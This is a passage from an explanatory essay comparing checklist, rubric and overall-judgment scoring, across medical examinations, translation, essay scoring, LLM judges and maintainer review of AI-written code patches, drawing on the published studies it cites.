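Supporters of expert judgment think separate criteria are especially prone to the first fault, because much of expertise is knowing what to skip and what to do first. Medical educators have collected the best evidence on this, because their examiners often score the same performance both on separate criteria and by overall judgment.

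### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), students or doctors move through timed stations. At each one, they perform a task, such as questioning an actor who plays a patient, while an examiner watches. The examiner may tick off actions on a checklist, give a global rating, or do both. A global rating can be one grade for the whole performance or several grades for broad qualities such as efficiency.

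Regehr and colleagues (1998), in *Comparing the Psychometric Properties of Checklists and Global Rating Scales*, tested 53 surgical residents (qualified doctors training as surgeons) on eight simulated operations. Two surgeons marked each operation, one using a checklist and then a global scale, and the other using only the global scale. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. Global ratings were about as informative whether or not the surgeon had first filled in a checklist.

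Level of training is a useful standard because it doesn't depend on either score. But it is only a rough guide to skill, and an examiner who can tell that a resident is senior may give a higher rating. The researchers found a similar pattern when they used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the results of the operations. Those evaluations are a better check, though they may also depend on expert opinion.

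In *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Hodges and colleagues asked 14 medical students, 14 family-practice residents and 14 experienced family doctors to interview two actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors received higher global ratings but lower checklist scores than the other groups. A likely explanation is that an experienced doctor asks a few well-chosen questions, while a student collects more points by working through every standard question.

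The participants also gave a diagnosis after two minutes and again at the end of the interview, and the three groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experienced doctors may have been better in ways that a diagnosis doesn't reveal, such as putting the patient at ease. Or a confident manner may have impressed the examiners. With 14 people in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference in accuracy.

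Many medical educators came to believe that checklists cannot detect growing expertise, largely because of those two psychiatric stations. Wood and Pugh (2019) tested this belief on results from 27 stations taken by internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Only one station had ratings that rose with training and checklist scores that did not. At 13 stations, the two rose equally.

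The studies may be compatible, because Wood and Pugh's residents were all still in training. Checklist scores could rise as a beginner becomes competent and then fall as a competent doctor learns which steps to skip, though neither study tested this directly. If scores do follow this pattern, a rubric that separates weak language models from good ones might not separate good ones from excellent ones.

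*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) covers 45 studies with 1,819 trainees. In each study, raters scored simulated procedures with both a yes-or-no checklist and a graded scale. Sixteen of the studies reported the correlation between the two scores, which averaged 0.76, so either score accounts for about 58% of the variation in the other. The two methods usually distinguished levels of training equally well, and when one did better, it was typically the graded scale.

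In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person gave both scores. One score probably influenced the other, which would make the methods look more alike than they are. Nearly all the tasks were technical, such as surgery and endoscopy, where an examiner can see much of the skill as separate actions. Ilgen and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to tasks that consist mainly of thinking, which is a serious limit on applying them to written medical advice.

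The match between the two scores also varies from task to task. Khan and Khan (2025), in *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores*, analyzed two ten-station examinations that 93 Saudi medical students took. Depending on the station, checklist scores accounted for between 35% and 87% of the variation in global ratings. In the second examination, the match was close for planning a patient's treatment and poor for taking a medical history. But in the first, the share ranged from 44% to 85% among the history stations alone, so the type of task explains only part of the difference between stations.

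Checklist scores and global ratings can correlate highly and still disagree about whether a performance should pass. *Agreement and reliability of global rating versus checklist scores* (Ibrahim, McCall and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods in a final examination for 36 medical students in Rwanda. Students' average scores on the two methods had a correlation of 0.92, yet examiners failed six performances in their global ratings, while no student fell below the pass mark on any checklist. A student can apparently earn enough ticks to pass even when an examiner thinks the performance as a whole was unacceptable, much as the answer with the late referral can score well on its rubric.

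The Rwandan result warrants some caution. At one station where an examiner failed a student, checklist scores averaged 73% with a standard deviation of 10.7 points. With a pass mark of 64.4%, one would expect several of the 36 students to fail that checklist.

### A test against medical knowledge

*Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) compared residents' checklist scores and overall ratings with their scores on a separate 100-question test of medical knowledge. Each of 144 Dutch residents treated one simulated emergency patient in front of one examiner. The examiner marked a checklist of critical decisions, such as recognizing a blocked airway, and rated the resident's overall performance from 1 to 10. Knowledge test scores had a correlation of 0.14 with checklist scores and 0.27 with overall ratings.

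Both correlations are low, and with about 140 residents a gap of that size could easily be chance. The checklist was also at a disadvantage because the residents did not all treat the same patient. They averaged more than 90% on three of the case checklists but only 40% on the fourth. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, differences between cases produced about 60% of the variation in checklist scores, so a resident's score depended more on the case than on skill. If the case each resident got was unrelated to their knowledge, removing those differences would raise the checklist's correlation from 0.14 to about 0.23, close to the overall rating's.

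Examiners seem to have allowed for the difficulty of the case when they gave overall ratings, which hardly varied between cases. This is an advantage in an examination, but it would matter less in Group Relative Policy Optimization, where a hard prompt lowers every score in the group.

### Separate criteria or yes-or-no items?

Most of these comparisons change two things at once. A typical checklist divides a performance into parts and allows only two verdicts on each. But many global scales also divide the performance. In the studies Ilgen and colleagues reviewed, global scales averaged six items and checklists 19. An examiner who grades six broad qualities and adds up the grades is scoring analytically. The research is therefore better evidence against long lists of yes-or-no items than against separate criteria.

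Dankbaar and colleagues included a scale of this kind. Examiners graded nine items from 1 to 7, six on clinical skill and three on communication. The total correlated at 0.85 with the overall rating, compared with 0.19 for the checklist. Its correlation with the knowledge test was 0.24, almost as high as the overall rating's.

This suggests that separate criteria can preserve most of what an overall rating captures, if examiners can grade them. But the same examiner gave both scores, and a single factor accounted for 65% of the variation in the nine grades. Some examiners may instead have formed one overall impression and based all nine grades on it, as Sadler found that teachers do.

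Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013), in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, reduced another source of bias by hiding the doctors' identities from the expert who graded their work. Fifteen newly qualified doctors, 15 cardiology residents and 15 consultants each made ultrasound images of the same healthy man's heart. The expert gave each doctor's set of images an overall grade from 1 to 5, then graded details of every image on a five-point scale and added up these detailed grades, for a maximum of 440 points.

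The overall grade and the detailed total both separated the three groups, and their correlations with the doctors' level were 0.76 and 0.74. A second expert scored ten of the sets, and the two experts agreed much more closely on the detailed total than on the overall grade. Much of that advantage came from the total's longer scale. When the researchers converted the total to an average grade, it was only slightly more reliable than the overall grade.

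Nielsen and colleagues suggest that their checklist did well partly because it used graded items. Even so, one consultant scored only 109 points, about the same as the typical new doctor. Yet every consultant had an overall grade of at least 3, while the typical new doctor had a 1. Missing images scored zero, so this consultant may have recorded a few good images and omitted many others. That would be the same kind of mismatch Hodges and colleagues found with experienced family doctors.

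A veterinary study comes closer to comparing grades with checklists. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, showed 12 raters videos of 12 students performing four tasks, such as putting a halter on a cow and stitching skin. Raters first marked a yes-or-no checklist and then graded six to eight broader qualities, most of which combined checklist items. Both methods scored separate aspects of performance, but the graded one was more reliable. A grade can distinguish a student who completes a step smoothly from one who succeeds after several clumsy attempts, while on a checklist both get a tick.

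The raters always used the checklist first, so they knew each performance better by the time they gave grades. The graded scales also included qualities that the checklists left out, such as economy of movement. Grading may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

The table compares reliability in the clinical studies. Some figures measure consistency between raters and others measure consistency across stations, so only figures in the same row are directly comparable.

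| Study | Type of consistency | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regehr and colleagues | Across stations | 0.79 | 0.85 alone, 0.89 after a checklist |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Ilgen and colleagues | Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Dankbaar and colleagues | Between raters | 0.30 for correct actions, 0.39 for timely ones | 0.50 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | Between raters | 0.95 (graded items) | 0.61 |
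| Read and colleagues, new raters | Across raters and stations | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | Across raters and stations | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Global ratings are more consistent across stations, but this may be partly because examiners use the same scale throughout, while each station has its own checklist. Neither method is generally more consistent between raters. The poor agreement on the emergency-care checklist is surprising for a list of yes-or-no decisions. The researchers discussed it with the raters, who came from several specialties, and found that the raters disagreed about which items were relevant.

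### Better checklists

Some examiners have changed their checklists in response to such problems. In *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020) complain that much research still treats every checklist as a list of yes-or-no items. Newer checklists focus on the essential parts of a task, combine small actions into larger items, and allow partial credit. An examiner might give full marks for a blood pressure reading within 5% of the true value and some credit for one within 10%.

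Homer and colleagues rescored a final medical examination to test how much this design affected the results. Their simpler scheme weighted all items equally and reduced three-level items to two levels. It changed the outcome for only eight students, or 3% of the class, but the researchers estimate that these were about 30% of the students near the pass mark. Dawes was right that different weights usually produce similar rankings, but the exceptions fall among people near the pass mark. Because the researchers changed the weights and the levels together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The original scheme also matched examiners' overall grades more closely than the simpler one did.

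Another approach is to choose different items. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) compared exhaustive lists with lists limited to findings that help a doctor choose between competing diagnoses. Earlier research had found that scores from the selective lists generalized better. Students also earn fewer points for routine thoroughness on a selective list. Rewarding that irrelevant quality may have lowered the experienced doctors' scores in the study by Hodges and colleagues.

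### Error marking by professional translators

In the clinical studies, the people who filled in checklists were usually as expert as those who gave global ratings. Research on machine translation also compares experts with non-experts, which helps separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the scoring method.

For years, the organizers of an annual machine translation competition relied partly on crowd workers, who gave each translation an overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to reassess leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English entries from the 2020 competition. The translators, who could see the whole document, marked each error and classified its type and severity. A translation lost 5 points for each major error, 1 point each for most minor errors, and 25 for a passage too garbled for anyone to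 mark individual errors.

The professionals ranked the translations very differently from the crowd, which had put some machine translations above human ones. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations. Experts who judged separate errors noticed differences that non-experts missed when they judged overall quality. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that analytic scoring is necessarily shallow.

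The comparison changes both the raters and the method, so Freitag and colleagues also asked professionals to give overall grades without marking errors. Those grades also tended to favor the human translations, so much of the reversal seems to come from expertise rather than from error marking. Some automatic measures based on language models agreed with the professionals' error scores better than the crowd did. For a developer who can't afford experts, crowd ratings may therefore be a worse substitute than an automatic measure.

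Many researchers now use professional error marking as the standard for testing automatic measures of translation quality. But it is slow, and in 2024 the competition adopted a cheaper method for its main rankings. Annotators highlight errors, label them as major or minor, and then give the passage an overall score. The overall score lets them penalize faults that the highlighted errors don't convey, such as dull prose in a translation that is accurate throughout.

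### Essays that fool scoring programs

Translators must understand a text to mark its errors, but early essay-scoring programs scored essays without understanding them. E-rater, made by the testing company ETS, measures features such as grammar, vocabulary and organization, then combines them using weights chosen to reproduce human examiners' scores. It is a model of the examiners, as Goldberg's formulas were models of psychologists. On ordinary student essays, such programs can agree with examiners about as well as examiners agree with one another.

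Writers who know how an essay-scoring program works can exploit it. In *Stumping E-Rater*, Powers and colleagues (2001) invited people to write essays that would receive the wrong score. One contributor got the highest possible score by repeating a few paragraphs dozens of times. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, worked with students to build BABEL, a program that produces grammatical nonsense full of rare words. A commercial scoring program gave one of its essays 5.4 out of 6. ETS later developed a filter to detect BABEL essays.

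Both of Messick's faults contributed, since the programs did not assess whether the argument made sense and gave higher scores for length and unusual words. Neither fault was obvious on ordinary essays, because students who write more and know more words also tend to write better. A current language model would easily recognize BABEL's nonsense, but the episode still shows the risk of testing a scoring method only on work by people who were not trying to exploit it.

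### AI essays and a Korean writing rubric

AI essays can also score high on a rubric when people apply it. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, reanalyzed scores for six essays by Korean school students and 24 by older language models, including GPT-4o. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature scored every essay on 16 criteria worth 100 points in total. The AI essays averaged 71.8 points and the students' essays 53.4, and each of the three readers gave the AI essays a higher average.

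Spelling and a suitably formal style accounted for 8.2 points of the 18.4-point gap. Every reader gave every AI essay full marks for spelling. The student essays had or tied for the highest average on creativity of content, creativity of expression and natural Korean phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on these criteria. The reliability of the three readers' average was 0.82 for the total score but only 0.41 for creativity of content and 0.23 for natural phrasing.

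The rubric covered the students' strengths as well as polish, and its two creativity criteria were worth 20 points. Without the criteria for spelling and formal style, the AI essays would still have led by about 10 points. Some of the students were also in elementary school, where the gap was 24.8 points, compared with 8.6 in high school, although each level had only two student essays.

The low agreement is weak evidence about experts, because the readers were undergraduates rather than experienced teachers or writers. They had helped design the rubric after learning which essays in an earlier set came from AI, and they guessed the source of each new essay as they scored it. Their ideas about AI writing may have influenced their scores for creativity. The researchers did not analyze a separate overall rating, so we don't know whether any reader would have preferred a student essay to an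 AI essay with a higher total score.

The uneven reliability would matter in training. If a model always spells correctly, its spelling score never changes, so differences in its reward come from the other criteria, including those on which readers agree least. A developer who looked only at the total score's reliability of 0.82 would overestimate how reliable those differences are.

### Outcomes that neither method defines

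Many of these studies use expert opinion as the standard at some point. If the standard is an overall rating, the best possible checklist can only equal it. To find out which method captures more expertise, researchers need an outcome that neither method defines. In Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, the separate features predicted such an outcome better than the doctors' overall ratings did. In the study by Hodges and colleagues, diagnostic accuracy supported neither the checklist nor the global rating.

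Tamblyn and colleagues (2007) followed 3,424 Canadian doctors for years after a national clinical examination. Doctors with lower communication scores later had more patient complaints that regulators considered justified. The study compared different skills, not different ways of scoring the same skill. But if examiners gave each performance both a checklist score and an overall rating, researchers could use the same records to test which better predicted complaints.

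A similar test could be run on AI medical answers. One group of doctors would score the answers with a rubric and another would rate them overall, so that neither score could influence the other. The researchers would then give each answer to people asked to imagine having the symptoms, and record what they decided to do and how quickly. If many readers of the answer with the late referral gave up before they reached the advice to call 911, the scoring method that had given that answer a low score would be the better one. The test should include excellent answers as well as poor ones, because the experienced doctors' low checklist scores suggest that criteria may fail mainly on high-quality work.

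Essays are harder to test because they have no comparable outcome. Prizes, sales and readers' votes are further opinions about quality, often from people with less expertise than the original judges.

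## When a list of criteria does not say which answer is better

A list of criteria that asks for both thoroughness and brevity does not determine whether a more thorough answer is better than a shorter one. Each judge has to decide how much weight to give each quality, and may do so without noticing. Two judges can therefore disagree without either making an error that an outcome could reveal. This differs from cases where a patient's later actions can show that one judge was right about a medical answer and another wrong.

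*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking, which is free, or taking the bus, which is faster for longer trips. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and the table shows two ways to weight them.

| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B | First weighting | Second weighting |
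|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | Met | Not met | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Not met | Met | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin with the second. The rubric permits both weightings, so two judges can pick different answers without either making a mistake.

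A rubric with fixed weights always produces a winner or a tie, but it doesn't resolve the conflict between the criteria. In the car accident example, the answer that sent the patient to hospital would have won if the warning signs had been worth more than 15 points instead of 10.

### The permitted-weights test

Pan and colleagues use a test to find out whether a rubric determines a winner:

1. State which weights the rubric permits.
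2. For each criterion, subtract B's score from A's. In the travel example, the differences are +1, +1, −1 and −1.
3. Find the smallest and largest weighted sum of these differences over all permitted weights.
4. Declare A the winner if both sums are positive and B the winner if both are negative. Otherwise, withhold a verdict.

If the travel rubric allows the two weightings in the table and every weighting between them, the sum ranges from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric doesn't determine which answer is better.

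Tighter limits on the weights settle more cases. Suppose a rubric has four criteria and each must have a weight between 0.20 and 0.40. An answer that wins on three criteria and loses on the fourth is then ahead by at least 0.20, because the three together count for at least 0.60 and the fourth for at most 0.40. A designer can also protect one criterion, without fixing its exact weight, by raising its upper limit. If safety may count for as much as 0.55, an answer that is better on everything except safety could be 0.10 behind, so the test is inconclusive.

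The strictest version of the test relies on dominance. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The dominant answer wins under any weights above zero, so nobody has to make a trade-off. Pan and colleagues compared this rule with the 0.20-to-0.40 limits on 30,425 human comparisons from the HUMAINE dataset. They reached a verdict in 78.0% of the comparisons using dominance and 80.5% using the limits. Where people had a clear preference, the extra verdicts from the limits contradicted it 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the dominance verdicts.

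Dominance becomes rarer as rubrics get longer. With five criteria, each of which can favor A, B or neither, there are 243 possible patterns, and the criteria conflict in 180 of them. With the 32 criteria of the medical rubric, one answer would dominate in fewer than one pattern in 200,000. Real answers are not spread evenly over the patterns, since a good answer tends to do well on many criteria, but each of two decent medical answers will probably beat the other on at least one criterion.

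### How language models handle conflicts

Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether language models withhold a verdict when criteria conflict. The benchmark has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks, such as comparing two numbers or converting units. A program checks each answer for correctness, completeness, format, brevity and use of a required word. In the main experiment, the models received an exact list of which answer was better on each criterion, so they did not have to read the answers. They also received the dominance rule and instructions to withhold a verdict on conflicts and not to invent weights or count how many criteria each answer won.

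Six models with step-by-step reasoning turned off handled every case of dominance and every tie correctly, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. The researchers then swapped the two answers to see whether the models would stick to their choices. GLM-4-9B, the model with the highest rate, chose whichever answer was labeled A both times in 766 pairs, which shows a position bias rather than a view about trade-offs. Across all the models, a model chose the same answer both times in 577 cases. In every one, it chose the answer that won on more criteria, which the instructions had forbidden.

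Reasoning almost eliminated the problem when the models had exact scores. Three models with reasoning turned on picked a winner in 2 of 9,720 judgments of conflicts. When models had to read the TradeoffBench answers and score the criteria themselves, the small model Qwen3-8B picked a winner in 84 of 400 judgments of conflicts, while the much stronger GPT-6.1-sol never did. But when the prompt no longer explained how to handle conflicts, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it did not state the trade-off it had made.

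Ordinary conversations were harder. In the MultiPref dataset, four people compare each pair of AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also choose the better answer overall. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two of the four have a graduate degree in the relevant field and two are crowd workers. Pan and colleagues took 23 conflicts in which all four people agreed on which answer was better on each criterion. Four reasoning models, again told to withhold a verdict on conflicts, picked a winner in 36% to 86% of their valid judgments. This did not break the rule, because each time one answer dominated the other by the model's own scores, so the models had scored the criteria differently from the people.

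### Different scores on the same criteria

People also score criteria differently from one another. Pan and colleagues used the dominance rule to predict each MultiPref rater's overall choice, first from that rater's own scores on the three criteria and then from the average scores of the other three raters. In the 2,707 cases where the rater had an overall preference and the rule produced a prediction from both sets of scores, the rater's own scores led to 16 wrong predictions (0.6%) and the other raters' scores led to 780 (28.8%). A single other rater's scores did about as badly in a similar comparison, so averaging was not the cause.

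These error rates exclude every case in which the rule gave no verdict, including all the conflicts. Even with the rater's own scores, the rule gave a verdict in only about 70% of cases. The 0.6% therefore shows that raters almost never preferred an answer when they thought the other was at least as good on all three criteria, not that three criteria can predict almost any overall judgment.

In these cases, the contradiction between rubric scores and overall judgments nearly disappeared when the same person gave both. Part of the apparent conflict therefore comes from people scoring the criteria differently. A developer who compares one person's rubric scores with another person's overall judgment might mistake this difference for a gap in the rubric.

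The size of that part is uncertain. Some raters may have chosen a favorite first and then marked it ahead on every criterion, as Sadler found teachers do. Helpfulness is also close to an overall judgment, so a rater who likes short answers may mark the shorter one as more helpful. A difference in how raters weigh the criteria then looks like a difference in how they score them.

### Different choices from the same scores

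Narrower criteria make trade-offs easier to see. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) had 21 language models compare answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and specificity, and separately choose the better answer overall. The study excluded two models whose verdicts depended heavily on the order of the answers. When two of the remaining models chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the separate qualities. For example, the 19 models split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight found the first more insightful.

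Cao and colleagues found the same pattern in seven people, who agreed on 57.6% of overall choices but 92.8% of judgments of separate qualities. The test had only 21 cases, which the researchers chose partly because models disagreed about them, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is.

Despite the high average, agreement was also weak on some important qualities. Models that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time about harmfulness but only 64.2% of the time about factual accuracy. Disagreements about accuracy usually do involve an error, because someone can check the facts.

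MultiPref provides a small but direct test of whether people make different trade-offs. In 23 pairs of answers, four people agreed on every criterion, but the criteria favored different answers. People made opposite overall choices in seven of these pairs. They made no opposite choices in another 50 pairs where they also agreed on every criterion but the criteria did not conflict.

Many of the dataset's other disputes also seem to be about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that raters disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs. In a sample of these pairs that the researchers read, length contributed to 38% of the disagreements and errors to 14%. In one pair, the answers to a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Reward models trained on such ratings favored one answer in the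 disputed pairs about as strongly as in pairs that people agreed on. A language model trained with those rewards would therefore learn one side's taste as if everyone shared it.

### Whose trade-offs should count

Experts have authority over some trade-offs but not all. A doctor can judge better than a patient how much a delay in calling an ambulance matters, but the person traveling to campus knows best whether a quick recommendation is worth more than a comparison of costs. The ballistics experts in Denver had no special authority to decide how much risk of injury the city should accept.

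Experts in one field can also share criteria and weigh them differently. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn lists five standard criteria for a scientific theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argued that these guide scientists' choices without fully determining them. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* discusses a stronger claim by another philosopher, Okasha, who used the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting to argue that no rule meeting certain reasonable conditions can turn each criterion's ranking of theories into one overall ranking. A rubric avoids this problem by using points instead of rankings, but someone then has to decide how many points for brevity equal a point for completeness.

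Equal weights still involve that decision, because they favor whichever answer meets more criteria. Equally weighted criteria may also differ in influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies judges that give graded scores instead of a yes or no. With these judges, a criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by the gap between the judge's average scores for answers that meet it and answers that don't. If the gap is 20 points for a criterion that is easy to check and 5 for a vague one, the first has four times the influence at equal weights.

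Developers can try to learn how people weigh different qualities from the answers they choose. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to the preferences in each of 17 datasets, leaving the models' judgments of the separate qualities unchanged. Average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. The best weights varied between datasets, and wordier answers tended to win in one dataset and lose in another.

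Individual trade-offs are harder to learn. Pan and colleagues used up to four earlier choices from each of 80 MultiPref raters to narrow the permitted weights. This produced 110 more verdicts, but 15% of those that could be checked against a clear preference were wrong. For two raters, no set of weights fitted even these few choices. A single set of weights can't represent someone who cares about brevity in one conversation and detail in the next.

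### Why training needs a ranking

A critic can object that withholding a verdict is possible only in evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the verdicts on a rubric have to become a single number, as Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) write in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*. Given any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so a numerical reward can't represent a goal that leaves some outcomes incomparable, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

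Giving both answers the same reward does not solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinetist. Neither career seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it the better choice, and that seems wrong. Similarly, if both travel answers get a reward of 0.50 and a small correction raises A to 0.51, training would favor A over B, although the choice between detail and brevity is as open as before.

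A developer could instead train only on pairs with the same winner under every permitted weighting. That would discard many comparisons, and the model would still trade detail against brevity in whatever way it had already learned. Judges can also become too cautious about picking a winner. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports on prompts meant to stop language models from favoring worse answers that include citations. On one set of questions, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer without citations 98 percentage points less often under the strictest prompt, as many of its verdicts became ties.

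Training can't avoid trade-offs, but developers can record which weights they chose and which verdicts depend on them. If one answer wins under every permitted weighting and an expert still prefers the other, someone has probably scored a criterion wrongly or the list is incomplete. If the winner changes with the weights, the expert may be making a different trade-off, in which case a more accurate judge would not remove the disagreement.

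## Code that passes its tests but that maintainers reject

In software, an automated verifier and an expert often judge the same work. To change a shared project, a developer submits a pull request, a proposed set of edits to the code (also called a patch). A program runs the project's tests on the edited code. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project, reads the edits and decides whether to merge them into the project.

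Much of the research uses SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is a reported problem that a person has already fixed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that patches are scored with two sets of tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and should keep passing, to check that the patch has not broken anything else. The model sees the problem report and the old code but not the tests. Its patch must pass every test in both sets, but no maintainer reads it.

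### Eighteen tasks from two projects

In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared test results with METR's own review of the code. It covered 18 tasks from METR's trial of developers' speed. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions and found none ready to merge. The table shows how many had each fault.

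| Fault | Passed the tests (4 submissions) | Failed the tests (11 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

Faults unrelated to the code's core functionality were about as common in submissions that passed the tests as in those that failed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes to repair a passing submission, about a third of the average time to complete a whole task. By that rough estimate, even rejected code could save a developer some work.

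Only four of the reviewed submissions had passed their tests, which is too few for a firm conclusion. If half of all passing submissions were ready to merge, METR would have had a 6% chance of finding none among four. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, who might have been more lenient or stricter. Both projects are large and demand thorough documentation and testing, so a smaller project might have accepted some of the code.

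### Review by maintainers

In METR's larger study, published in March 2026, four people who maintain scikit-learn, Sphinx or pytest reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models wrote the code, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch. It asked them to review as usual but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This excused the one fault that all four passing submissions shared in the earlier study.

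The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past. They accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this figure as the best result anyone could expect from the review and adjusted the models' results to match:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate for AI patches ÷ acceptance rate for human patches

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the adjusted rate is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

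The adjustment assumes that all the human patches deserved acceptance, that maintainers wrongly reject good AI patches equally often, and that they never accept bad ones. But a project's standards may have risen since it merged the human patches, in which case some of those rejections were correct and the adjusted rate is too high. If maintainers accept 10% of bad patches by mistake, the true rate in the example is 41% instead of 50%. Maintainers may also have accepted some human patches because they recognized them from their own projects, which would make the adjusted rate too low. With only 47 human patches, the 68% acceptance rate could range from about 55% to 81% by chance alone, and the adjusted rate from 42% to 62%.

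After the adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rates. Maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed. Even if the true baseline were 55%, more than a third of those patches would still have failed review.

The gap also does not depend on small objections late in review. METR asked maintainers what percentage of the way each patch had come toward being mergeable, and 85% of the human patches scored at least 80%. The gap was about the same when METR counted patches that scored at least 80%, rather than only those that maintainers accepted.

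The evidence that the gap was growing was weaker. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test pass rate (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a trend. In scikit-learn, the gap appeared to shrink.

METR did not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually revises their code after a reviewer comments on it. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults, and all five models are now more than a year old.

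### Faults that better tests could catch

The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some patches did not fix the problem or contained bugs, and some broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. A bug that the tests missed shows that the test suite was incomplete, and someone can add a test for it. More tests of the program's output would not catch wordy code or ignored conventions, because the output is already right.

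A project called SWE-ABS gives a rough idea of how many of the patches maintainers reject better tests could catch. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that when SWE-ABS strengthened the benchmark's tests, about 20% of the patches from 30 leading agents that had passed the original tests failed the new ones. If about half of passing patches deserve rejection, as METR's adjusted figures suggest, the stronger tests would catch at most two-fifths of those. The two figures come from different projects and agents, and some of the stronger tests reject good code, so the true share could be quite different.

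*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault that tests of behavior can't catch. One task in FrontierCode, a benchmark by the company Cognition, asks for a single function through which a program will print all its warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line of that warning would go to the new place. The maintainer who wrote the task's criteria made this a reason for rejection.

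That objection is a prediction about future work on the code, and how easy that work will be is much of what maintainers mean by quality. The prediction may be good, or nobody may ever make the change it anticipates. Some other quality standards, such as formatting, are easy to check automatically. FrontierCode also runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there do not detect the problem they were written for.

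### Tests that reject good code

Tests also sometimes fail valid code. METR's maintainers reviewed a small number of failed patches, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. OpenAI found a much larger problem when it searched where such errors were likely.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or problem descriptions of 82 tasks (59.4%), although three experts had screened every task when OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024. The 59.4% rate applies only to these difficult tasks. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, though there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit.

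In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task asked for a tool to read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data to expect. The tests loaded a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a patch that solved the problem with a function of any other name failed.

In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that were not in the task description. In one case, a developer had fixed three problems with a mathematical function in a single pull request. The task description included only one of them, but the tests covered all three.

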